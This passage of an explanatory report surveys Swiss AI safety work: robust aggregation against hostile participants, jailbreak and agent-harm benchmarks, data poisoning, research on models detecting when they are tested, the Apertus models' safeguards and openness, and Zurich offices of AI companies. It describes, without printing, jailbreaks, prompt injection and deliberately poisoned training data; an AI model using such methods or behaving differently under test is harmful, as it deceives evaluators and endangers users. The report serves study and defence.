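Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* of the *n* participants are hostile, so it tolerates at most 48 hostile participants out of 100. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes an adapted version that works for any hostile share below one half, or up to 49 out of 100. No method can tolerate a larger share in general, because if half the participants are hostile, the server cannot distinguish them from the honest half.

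The guarantee also requires the honest updates to agree fairly closely. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example in which the median fails. Three honest updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.1. If two hostile participants send large negative numbers, the median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way even though the median excludes the extreme values. The paper proves that Krum can fail under similar conditions. Honest participants can reduce the problem by computing each update from more data, which makes their updates less noisy.

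Krum keeps only one update, so it discards most of the honest ones. Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, present the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although the 2022 paper had proved a related property for its adapted version. With 100 participants, ten of them hostile, they show that MultiKrum's squared error is at most about 2.6 times the variance of the honest updates if it averages the 90 lowest-scoring updates, compared with a bound of about 6.6 times for Krum.

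### When honest participants hold different data

A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic would send different updates even if both were honest, so the server may fail to tell an honest outlier from an attacker.

Guerraoui's group proposed an extra step for this case in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023). The server first replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median. In the five-hospital example, mixing turns all four honest updates into 1.0 and changes the hostile −100 to about −24. Mixing matters more when the honest updates are far apart, because each mixed update is a better estimate of the honest average. Krum alone uses a single participant's update, so when honest data differ, its worst-case error stays large even if only one participant in a hundred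 is hostile.

Some error remains however long the training runs. With mixing, this error is proportional to (*f*/*n*) × *G*², where *G*² is the most that the honest updates can vary around their average. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller error under the same assumptions, except by a constant factor.

Those assumptions turned out to be generous. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, pointed out later that year that a fixed limit on disagreement fails even for a task as basic as fitting a line to data, because honest participants can disagree more when the model is further from a good solution. They used a second number, *B*, for how fast the disagreement grows. The hostile share then has to stay below 1/(2 + *B*²), and the error that no algorithm can avoid in the worst case is proportional to

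*f* / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*) × *G*².

With *B* = 1 and 100 participants, at most 33 may be hostile. The fraction in front of *G*² is about 0.14 with ten hostile participants and 3 with thirty, so tripling their number makes the unavoidable error 21 times as large.

This theory suits training across hospitals or phones better than training at frontier AI companies, which generally control the machines they use. Bareilles and colleagues see a wider use, because planting bad training data can have much the same effect as sending bad updates. But the guarantees hold only with a known set of participants and a cap on how many are hostile. Text scraped from the web has neither, so Krum alone seems unlikely to protect the training data of a large language model.

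The research continues. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing these methods, cites two 2025 papers by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, including one on learning with untrusted participants. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (September 2026) still cites Krum and mixing.

### Three benchmarks

Nicolas Flammarion's group at EPFL and its former members have worked mostly on measurement. They contributed to RobustBench, JailbreakBench and AgentHarm, none of which is solely an EPFL project.

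*RobustBench* (2020), by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a common test for image classifiers. Three of the eight authors were at EPFL, including Edoardo Debenedetti, who later led AgentDojo at ETH Zurich. The test runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack had already found weaknesses that the original papers missed in almost every defence it was tried on. In the best-known ranking, the attacks may shift each colour value in a small picture by up to 8 steps out of 255. The score is the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly.

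*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the top score in that ranking as 75.28%. The same model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. Slight changes can therefore still fool the most robust model on about a quarter of the pictures. A stronger attack might lower the score, because RobustBench tests models but does not certify their robustness, which Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich tries to do. None of the 98 models in the ranking is newer than 2024, so the field has probably moved on to language models before solving the problem for pictures.

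*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) does a similar job for chatbots. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. The benchmark pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests test for excessive caution, because a model that refuses both is reacting to the topic. Half of the twelve authors were at the University of Pennsylvania, three at EPFL and two at ETH Zurich.

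The score is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds, so a judge must decide whether each attack succeeded. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. The best judge, a language model with custom instructions, agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time. A simple check for set phrases agreed only 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless responses.

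The choice of judge still distorts results in 2026. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports one procedure that appeared to succeed 100% of the time under a check for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a newer industry test, could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because models have changed. A single current JailbreakBench score for "chatbots" would therefore be misleading. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed at a cost of under 300 dollars, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

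*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests whether an agent will carry out a harmful task for its own user, whereas AgentDojo assumes an honest user and a hostile outsider. AgentHarm has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 with variants. As in AgentDojo, the tools are simulated. In one task, a user asks for a forged passport. Code checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a language model checks only whether the email makes the request. An agent that passes some checks gets partial credit, and the test records refusals separately.

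Counting completed steps as well as refusals makes a difference, as scores from *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, show:

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Score on harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 80.1% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.6% | 88.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 47.2% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 16.5% | 74.1% |

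Llama has the lowest harm score partly because it was a weak agent, as Command R+ was on AgentDojo. Claude's result is better evidence of safety because Claude could do the tasks but mostly refused.

The Princeton leaderboard covers only models from 2024, and more recent results come from developers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives AgentHarm answer rates of 14% and 4% for two versions of the model, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives a violation rate of 30%. These rates are not directly comparable with the harm scores above. If xAI measured both models in the same way, the newer Grok complied with malicious requests more often than its predecessor.

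EPFL played a small part in AgentHarm, which came mainly from Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper lists EPFL only as an additional affiliation of Maksym Andriushchenko.

### Tournesol

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician and science YouTuber who worked at EPFL, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a co-author of the Krum paper, argue in their French book *Le fabuleux chantier* (2019) that recommendation algorithms are already a safety problem. A video platform's algorithm influences what billions of people watch. If it is designed to maximize watch time, it may promote false or hateful videos because people keep watching them. Its goal would then be badly chosen. Anyone with enough fake accounts can also influence what it recommends. Researchers disagree about how much recommendations change people's views, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

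Hoang and colleagues built Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare two YouTube videos and mark on a scale which one people should see more of. The software turns each volunteer's comparisons into a personal score for each video, with wider gaps between scores for stronger preferences. It then combines the personal scores into a public one.

A median would not be enough here. Most videos have few raters, and if only one person has rated a video, the median is whatever that person chose. In *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), Allouah, Guerraoui, Hoang and Oscar Villemaud proposed a median with a pull towards zero. If the personal scores are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the public score is the value of *z* that minimises

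*z*²/(2*L*) + |*z* − *x*₁| + |*z* − *x*₂| + …

The constant *L* is the most that one person with one vote can change the result. With *L* = 0.1, a lone user who gives a video 100 raises its public score to only 0.1. If 100 users each give it 5, the score is 5, and it remains 5 when a hostile user gives the video −1,000. The drawback of this protection is that ten sincere users who each give a good video 5 can raise its score only to 1.

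The limit applies to each account, so a person with a thousand accounts could have a thousand times the influence. Tournesol tries to prevent this by giving more weight to accounts it has reason to trust, for example because other trusted users vouch for them. This doesn't make the volunteers representative of the public, so even a fair combination of their judgments may not reflect what the public thinks.

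### A programme or separate groups?

Several of the people behind this work have left EPFL, including Hoang and El Mhamdi, who is now at École Polytechnique in France. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment*, Andriushchenko finished a doctorate under Flammarion in 2024 and now leads a group at the institute, which is in Germany. In February 2026, the British government funded Andriushchenko and two colleagues there to study whether models can detect when they are being tested, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

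Flammarion remains at EPFL, as does Julien Fageot, who co-wrote the MultiKrum proof. Flammarion's collaboration with Andriushchenko also continued after the move. With Thomas Kuntz and others, they published *OS-Harm* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. It covers malicious users, prompt injection, and harm that the model causes when nobody is attacking it. The ETH Zurich work on prompt injection does not cover this last category.

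Robert West's Data Science Lab is now the EPFL group that most openly uses the term "alignment", which means making a model's goals match what people intend. In February 2026 EPFL advertised a postdoctoral post there on "AI alignment and safe AI", with a role in developing Apertus. Julian Minder, West and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that extra training on a narrow subject leaves traces inside a model. By comparing the model's internal activity before and after the training, they could often identify the subject even while the model was reading unrelated text. An auditor could use this method to look for a purpose that someone had trained into a model, though the traces may be fainter after more varied training.

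EPFL seems to have separate groups with related interests rather than a safety programme. Its AI Center brings early-career researchers together with professors across the university, and its *Our Fellows & Researchers* lists 45 of them. Only two have safety in their stated field, and another four have interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One of the two, Andi Nika, is listed under "Safe and Robust AI", but the description is about organising groups of language models to solve complex tasks. Relevant work can also appear under other labels. Orr Paradise, listed under verification, develops models that prove to a checking algorithm that their answers are correct, which could one day give users a guarantee of correctness that benchmarks cannot provide.

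EPFL AI Center's *The Center* lists programmes that include innovation, education, humanitarian work and a citizens' deliberation on AI. Safety research at EPFL depends more on individual professors than on these programmes, so a student who wants to do it has to find a professor with a suitable project. Students in Lausanne have also started their own reading groups on alignment.

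## What is Apertus, and how does the national AI programme treat safety?

Apertus is a family of language models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano built together and published in full, including the training data and code. Safety is one of the aims of the Swiss AI Initiative, the national programme behind the models, but Apertus's designers have put more effort into using training data lawfully than into making the models hard to misuse.

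### The programme and its computing time

ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss National AI Institute in October 2024 to give the initiative a long-term home. According to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme draws on more than 800 researchers at over ten institutions. It mainly offers them time on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs, the processors that do the calculations in AI training. The programme planned to allocate 10 to 20 million GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour) in 2026. Projects that need more than 500,000 GPU hours apply in one of two yearly calls, and smaller ones can apply at any time.

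The latest large call, EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative – 4th Call for Large Projects*, closed in September 2026. It asks applicants to meet several of seven criteria. One is advancing "core AI capabilities", which covers alignment and safety as well as scalability and efficiency. "AI Safety" is also one of nine topics of special interest, along with health, robotics and climate modelling. A project can therefore win computing time without addressing safety, and safety projects compete with all the others.

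The initiative allocated 8.5 million GPU hours in the previous call. The announcement gives only that total, not the share that went to safety. The programme has supported some safety work over its life, since its projects include Florian Tramèr and Martin Vechev's evaluation framework for language models. The main training run of the larger Apertus model took about 6 million GPU hours, equivalent to 70% of the call's total. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus takes a significant share of the public computing available. Apertus's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges that people disagree about the allocation.

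### What the team released

The first version of Apertus came out on 2 September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, according to Swisscom (2025). It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, according to *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025). About 40% of the data is not in English. The team also wrote some 46,000 training examples for Romansh, a Swiss national language with around 60,000 speakers.

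Most models that companies call open are only open-weight, meaning people can download and run the trained parameters but cannot see the training data. The Apertus team also published its training code, the scripts that rebuild the dataset, and copies of the model from different stages of training. An outsider could in principle repeat the whole process, although the team estimates this would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

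The team also planted material in the training data for research. Some of it tests whether the model memorises text. A smaller set of "poisoned" examples lets researchers study how an attacker might influence a model by tampering with its data. Such experiments are difficult for outsiders to run on a commercial model because they don't know what else it was trained on.

### Opt-outs and personal data

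Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to visit certain pages. Developers who respect these files usually apply the version in force when the crawler visited. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles would still be in a 2019 copy of the web.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs retroactively. They ranked websites by how much text each contributed, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and collected their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers by then, they removed its text from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They treated a missing file as permission, and the method does not remove articles that others have reposted on sites without a block.

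Opt-outs were harder to apply to images, which the team added in version 1.5. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that many image collections record only the server that hosts a picture, not the page on which it appeared, so the team could not apply opt-outs by website. One large collection did keep the page addresses. From that collection, the team excluded the sites known to object, which removed about 2% of it. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were on record would have removed about 96%.

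To protect privacy, the team used software to replace email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. The software finds these details by their fixed patterns, so it would miss private information without one, such as a sentence about a named person's illness. The team also scored documents in nine languages for abusive content and removed the worst 5% in each language.

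### Skipping tokens to limit memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and it can memorise passages that appear many times in its training data. This is a problem if a passage is private or under copyright. To limit this, the Apertus team used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training signal.

Suppose the model is reading "The witness lives in Locarno now" and has reached the word "lives". The table shows the probability the model gave to each correct word and the resulting error.

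| Word | Probability | Error, −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| lives | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| in | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Locarno | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| now | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Ordinary training averages all four errors, which gives 1.03, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that number. The quickest way to reduce it is to learn "Locarno". If Goldfish loss skips that word, training averages only the other three errors, which gives 0.61, and this sentence no longer trains the model to predict where the witness lives.

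During training, Apertus skips about one token in fifty, chosen by a formula applied to the preceding 50 tokens, so a repeated passage has the same gaps each time. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model had memorised everything else and predicted each missing token correctly half the time, it would reproduce the full passage about once in a thousand attempts. If it predicted each one correctly 90% of the time, it would succeed in about 35% of attempts. The method should therefore protect surprising text better than predictable text.

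The team tested this with passages from old books, which it had inserted into the training data between one and 128 times each. Given the start of a passage, the models reproduced no more of the rest than they did for books that were not in the training data. This is strong evidence because the team knew how often each passage had appeared.

Of 10,672 test passages, the model reproduced 22 largely word for word, all from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web has many slightly different copies of these texts, and one extra line break changes which tokens the formula skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. The same weakness presumably applies to a leaked document that people repost in several formats, where protection would matter.

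### A written charter

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also wrote an 11-article charter on how the model should behave, drawing on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. Most of the charter concerns ordinary good conduct, such as accuracy and courtesy. Article 10, which is closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers, requires that humans keep ultimate control and rules out "any form of self-preservation or power-seeking".

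The team asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Excluding neutral answers, 97.3% of responses were in favour, but few people would object to a principle such as preventing harm. Asking respondents to rank the articles was more informative because it forced them to choose. They ranked sound reasoning first and also placed preventing harm and human control high, while long-term orientation came lower.

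To train Apertus on the charter, the team collected about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects and had several models answer them. A separate model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, then used the charter to rate how well each answer fitted Swiss values, on a scale from 1 to 9. Further training steered Apertus towards the higher-rated answers. The team tested Qwen3-32B on answers that had deliberately been made worse, which shows that it can recognise a bad answer but not that it interprets the charter as a Swiss person would.

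The other 381,000 or so prompts went to a general-purpose scoring model without the charter. "Controversial" here meant ideologically divisive, so the ban on power-seeking probably mainly affected how Apertus talks about politics and values. Training on such questions is a poor way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown.

Version 1.5 has a separate stage of charter training, but only the 8-billion-parameter model went through it.

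### Safety scores

HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, with and without a human-written jailbreak, so a lower score is safer. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used it to compare the first version of Apertus with other downloadable models.

| Model | Fully open? | Overall | Direct requests | Human jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Yes | 31.9% | 10.3% | 36.2% |
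| Apertus 8B | Yes | 35.2% | 16.2% | 39.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Yes | 22.5% | 9.7% | 25.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | Yes | 8.0% | 5.3% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 38.8% | 24.7% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 49.4% | 29.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 10.6% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

Apertus 70B refuses most harmful requests when someone asks plainly, but a basic jailbreak succeeds more than a third of the time. The model did better than Llama and Gemma and much worse than EuroLLM and Qwen. On BBQ, a test of social bias, it scored 67.4%, below every open-weight model in the comparison.

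The results across languages are more encouraging. Safety training often works best in English, so translating a harmful request can be enough to get a model to answer it. On LinguaSafe, a test in 12 languages, Apertus 70B's average harm score across five categories was between about 47 and 49 in every language, including Thai and Hungarian. The model was about as safe in the other languages as in English, though its scores were not good in any of them. The test also covers only a small share of the 1,811 languages in the model's training data.

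Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not try to make Apertus resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove its safeguards with further training. They decided that companies deploying the model should add their own protections. They also worried that too much caution would make it less useful. Their reasoning is sound for determined attackers, who would retrain the model anyway, but weaker for careless companies that offer Apertus to the public without adding protections.

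The team relied more on filtering the training data. *Is Swiss LLM ready for enterprise adoption*, a page by LatticeFlow AI, which sells AI evaluations, describes this as preventing the model from learning dangerous things. That seems too generous, because the abuse filter was trained on examples of bigotry and violence and would probably let through a dry laboratory protocol or hacking tutorial. Opt-outs and privacy filters do not screen for dangerous knowledge.

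Before release, testers also tried by hand to get the model to help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified a delay. For version 1.5, they extended the manual tests to offensive hacking and to prompt injections in images or sound.

### Version 1.5 and the gap to commercial models

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). They made it by training the first version further rather than building a new model. It accepts images and audio, can reason before it answers, and handles four times as much text at once as the first version. The project's website, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, still listed it as current in late November. The official roadmap puts version 2 in 2027. For 1.5, Xu and colleagues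 gave the larger model only half of its planned training to free computing time for the next generation.

Apertus is well behind the best commercial models. An engineer at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that version 1 was around two years behind the leading American models when it launched. This is one person's estimate, and the engineer has an interest in Apertus doing well, but test scores also suggest that it is behind. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the first 70B model scored 30.6%, while guessing would give 25%. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size, scored 59.6%.

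Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap but not closed it. The smaller model scores up to 20 points higher in mathematics when it reasons before answering. Artificialy still finds Apertus weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step agent tasks. The digital agency Liip tested Apertus on questions about Zurich and found that the sources did not support too many of its statements. Liip has not used Apertus in a client project. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with frontier models.

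Apertus's strength is translation. In a blind test by bilingual readers, the small Apertus 1.5 model scored 77 out of 100 for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, while two other open models scored 3.5 and 0. The canton of Ticino runs Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

Training the first 70B model took about 6.7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. If the extra training for version 1.5 took the same number of calculations per token, the total is roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴, still below the threshold. A larger version 2 could exceed it.

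### Does full openness make AI safer?

The case for publishing everything is that outsiders can then check a developer's claims. For example, any researcher with enough computing time can repeat the memorisation test on the same passages. AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Ibrahim that it chose the model partly because research sometimes requires knowing exactly what data a model was trained on. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the public summary of the training data 87% for transparency and 84% for usefulness, but only 48% for the clarity of its general information.

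However, nobody can read all 15 trillion tokens of training data, and knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to predict everything it will do. Most of the known benefits of openness so far concern provenance, privacy and copyright. There is less evidence that it has helped anyone find a dangerous behaviour in Apertus that ordinary testing would have missed.

The case against releasing the model openly is that nobody can take it back. If a company discovers that its hosted chatbot helps people make weapons, it can fix the problem for every user or switch the chatbot off. Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads of Apertus, and Lavrovsky knows of over a hundred modified versions. Since version 1.5, people must accept a usage policy before downloading the final models. This also lets the team send them updates, but the team cannot make anyone install an update or delete a copy.

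Much of the benefit of inspection comes from publishing the data, code and test results, while the loss of control comes from publishing the parameters. A developer could publish the first three and keep the parameters on its own servers, but then outside researchers could no longer study the inside of the model, and Ticino could not run it on machines it controls.

The dispute has little practical importance at Apertus's present level of capability. Apertus barely beats guessing on hard science questions, so it is unlikely to give much help to someone building a weapon. Withdrawing it would also make little difference, because anyone who wants a more capable model can already download Llama or Qwen. The exception may be propaganda in Romansh, since Apertus translates into it much better than the other free models tested, but that would reach few people.

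That could change even if Apertus stays two years behind the leading models, because it would still gain the capabilities they had two years earlier. The significance of a new version depends on how much it adds to the models people can already download. The team would have to measure this before each release because it could not act on the result afterwards.

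## What do frontier AI companies' Zurich offices mean for local safety work?

Several companies whose models are well ahead of Apertus also do AI research in Zurich. Most of their known work there makes models more capable rather than safer. Critics say the offices take people away from Swiss universities, and supporters say they give people a reason to stay in Switzerland, but neither side has good figures.

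### Who is in Zurich

Google has had engineers in Zurich since 2004, and its newer rivals have hired some of their Zurich staff from it. In December 2024 OpenAI recruited Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, and set up a Zurich office around them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted them to research multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

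The three founders stayed about six months before leaving for Meta in June 2025, according to IQ.wiki's *Lucas Beyer*. Meta also has a Zurich office, so they may not have had to leave the city. OpenAI kept its office. ICTjournal's *Les géants américains de la tech à l'assaut des talents suisses* (2026) still lists it among the American firms in Zurich, along with Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Anthropic.

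Anthropic announced its Zurich office in February 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that Neil Houlsby, who had spent ten years at Google DeepMind, would run it. By November 2026, about 20 people said on LinkedIn that they worked on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and half of them had joined in the previous six months, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) reported that Anthropic's London office had about 200 staff in May.

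Anthropic's Zurich office may soon be much larger. People familiar with the lease told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that the company had rented space for about 150 desks in a former post office, which would be ready in the first half of 2027. Neither Anthropic nor the landlord has confirmed this.

Apple has done research in Zurich since it bought the start-up Faceshift in 2015. It is taking new offices there with room for 500 to 700 people, according to press reports cited in Inside IT's *Apple bezieht Grossbüro in Zürich* (2026). The size of its research team is hard to establish because Apple has given the same figure of about 600 Swiss employees since 2016, and most of them work in marketing and sales.

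| Company | In Zurich since | Size | Known AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2004 | Several thousand staff of all kinds | Google DeepMind research, including computer vision |
| Apple | 2015 (research) | About 20 research and development vacancies in October 2026 | Machine learning, including models that combine text and images |
| OpenAI | Late 2024 | Three researchers at the start | Multimodal models |
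| Anthropic | Early 2025 | About 20 AI staff in November 2026 | Pre-training and multimodal models |

### What the offices work on

When Anthropic announced the office, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that Houlsby's team would focus on "core technical challenges in safe, and responsible ML and AI". The statement appears on the website of Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to companies.

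Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* describes a Zurich team that helps develop the company's next large language models and works mainly on multimodal capabilities. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The sample projects include speeding up attention, preparing large datasets and running one training job across thousands of processors. Another, building visualisations of a model's internals, is closer to safety research, though engineers also use such tools to find ordinary bugs.

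The job site Nejo has listed a second kind of research role at Anthropic in Zurich, in post-training. This later stage of training shapes how a model responds to people, including what it refuses to do, so the job could involve safety work. Anthropic has also advertised for someone to advise large companies that might buy Claude, which suggests that the office no longer does only research.

A multimodal pre-training team is not a safety team, because a model that reads images better is more useful whether or not it is safe. Anthropic would probably reject a sharp line between safety and capabilities. It presents its purpose as building safe and steerable systems, and some safety problems are hard to study without access to the most capable models. The need for access is a reasonable argument for having safety researchers at a frontier company, but not for counting the pre-training team among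 them.

Google's researchers have contributed to security research at ETH Zurich by helping its SPY Lab design CaMeL. This collaboration doesn't show how much such research Google does in its own Zurich office.

### Why they choose Zurich

AI companies come to Zurich mainly to hire researchers. In Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, Houlsby says that near ETH Zurich you can meet AI researchers over a beer. Houlsby was talking to an agency whose job is to attract companies, but the hiring record supports the point. OpenAI and Anthropic both hired the first leaders of their Zurich offices from Google. Google's two decades in the city may have mattered to them as much as ETH did, because experienced researchers had settled there. A company that wants to hire one of these researchers may find it easier to open an office in Zurich than to persuade a family to move to California.

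Cost is another reason. American companies can hire leading researchers in Europe for a fraction of what they cost in Silicon Valley, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. Income tax on high salaries is lower in Zurich than in London or Paris, which probably helps with recruitment, though it's hard to say how much.

Swiss immigration law makes it easier to hire EU citizens than most other foreigners. Under the free movement agreement with the EU, a French or Polish engineer can take a job in Zurich on much the same terms as a Swiss one. To hire someone from India or the United States, an employer normally has to show that it found nobody suitable in Switzerland or the EU, and the government limits the number of permits each year. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas but warns applicants it cannot do so for every role or candidate.

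Swiss immigration law exempts employers from searching for a Swiss or European candidate first when they hire a foreigner with a Swiss degree whose work is of high scientific or economic interest. An Indian who has just finished a doctorate at ETH Zurich is therefore easier to hire than an equally good Indian researcher in Bangalore. Because it is otherwise hard to recruit from outside Europe, this gives companies one more reason to recruit from Swiss universities.

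### How much they pay

In spring 2026 Anthropic advertised Zurich jobs for AI researchers and engineers at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year. The average AI engineer in Switzerland earns about 113,600 francs, according to job-site figures cited in *Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026). Anthropic's range is about two and a half to almost six times that average.

Few people will earn the top figure. Such positions typically require a doctorate and original publications, according to the AI consultant Mike Schwede, cited in The Local (2026). But universities would want to hire these same people as professors. The economist Michael Siegenthaler did not find the salaries unrealistic and described a "bidding war" for the best developers of AI models.

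Zurich may not be a cheap location for Anthropic, even if Europe generally is. Benn reports that the company offers a developer in New York the equivalent of 254,000 to 321,000 francs, less than the top of the Zurich range. But the two jobs differ, and the most sought-after specialists in Silicon Valley reportedly get packages worth tens of millions.

These salaries would also make it hard for public research to compete. If Anthropic filled 150 desks with researchers at the bottom of its advertised range, their salaries would total 42 million francs a year, compared with the 20 million franc grant that launched the Swiss AI Initiative. The comparison is rough, since some desks would go to sales and support staff.

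### Three careers

Javier Rando is the clearest example of a researcher moving from Swiss safety research to a frontier company. Rando took a master's degree at ETH Zurich and began a doctorate there in 2023 on a fellowship from its AI Center. Rando's *CV* lists a contract to look for risks in OpenAI's models that overlapped with the doctorate. In the summer of 2024, Rando interned on a safety team at Meta. According to the personal website *Javier Rando*, Rando is now a safety researcher at Anthropic while finishing the doctorate under Florian Tramèr.

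Rando left a university for Anthropic but still works on safety. Rando's current interests include agent security and training data poisoning, which is easier to study at a company that trains frontier models. Rando does not say which Anthropic office the job is in, so the move isn't evidence that the Zurich office does safety research.

Edoardo Debenedetti, who led AgentDojo and CaMeL, chose a start-up. Debenedetti reports on a personal website working as a research scientist at AI Sequrity Company while completing a doctorate, also under Tramèr. Before that, Debenedetti was an intern at Meta and a student researcher at Google, according to AI Sequrity Company.

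Tramèr, by contrast, moved from industry to academia, spending a year at Google Brain (later part of Google DeepMind) before starting his group at ETH Zurich. The group now has eight doctoral students, including Rando and Debenedetti, and one postdoctoral researcher. If Tramèr had stayed at Google, those students would have needed another supervisor, and Zurich might not have had a group working on prompt injection. One professor changing jobs can therefore affect local safety research more than several new graduates doing so.

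These careers also show that university and company research overlap. Rando and Debenedetti both took industry jobs before finishing their doctorates. They have also written papers with Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. Carlini co-wrote at least two of the ten papers listed on ML Anthology's page *Debenedetti, Edoardo*. One person's publication list is not enough to estimate how often ETH Zurich and the companies publish together.

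### Security start-ups

People who want to work on AI security in Zurich have options besides universities and frontier companies. ETH Zurich researchers, including Martin Vechev, founded the evaluation company LatticeFlow AI in 2020, and it worked with Vechev's group on the COMPL-AI benchmarks. Invariant Labs, another ETH Zurich spin-off, built security tools for AI agents. AgentDojo has six authors, including three Invariant Labs researchers. Lakera, a Zurich company founded in 2021, sells software that screens language models' inputs and outputs for attacks such as prompt injection.

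Foreign security companies have bought two of the three. Boston-based Snyk acquired Invariant Labs in June 2025, and the Israeli company Check Point announced in September 2025 that it would buy Lakera. The buyers sell security products rather than frontier models, so the acquisitions probably did not move many people into capabilities research, but they gave foreign owners control of both companies. AI Sequrity Company is harder to count as Swiss, since its team also includes a doctoral student at Imperial College London.

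Raphael Tobler, president of the Swiss Startup Association, told the newspaper NZZ that a lack of capital and appetite for risk pushes some AI companies to Silicon Valley. Start-ups in Switzerland also have to compete with the American offices for staff. The entrepreneur Pascal Kaufmann described trying to hire someone when an American company thirty metres away offers several times the salary.

### Do the offices drain talent?

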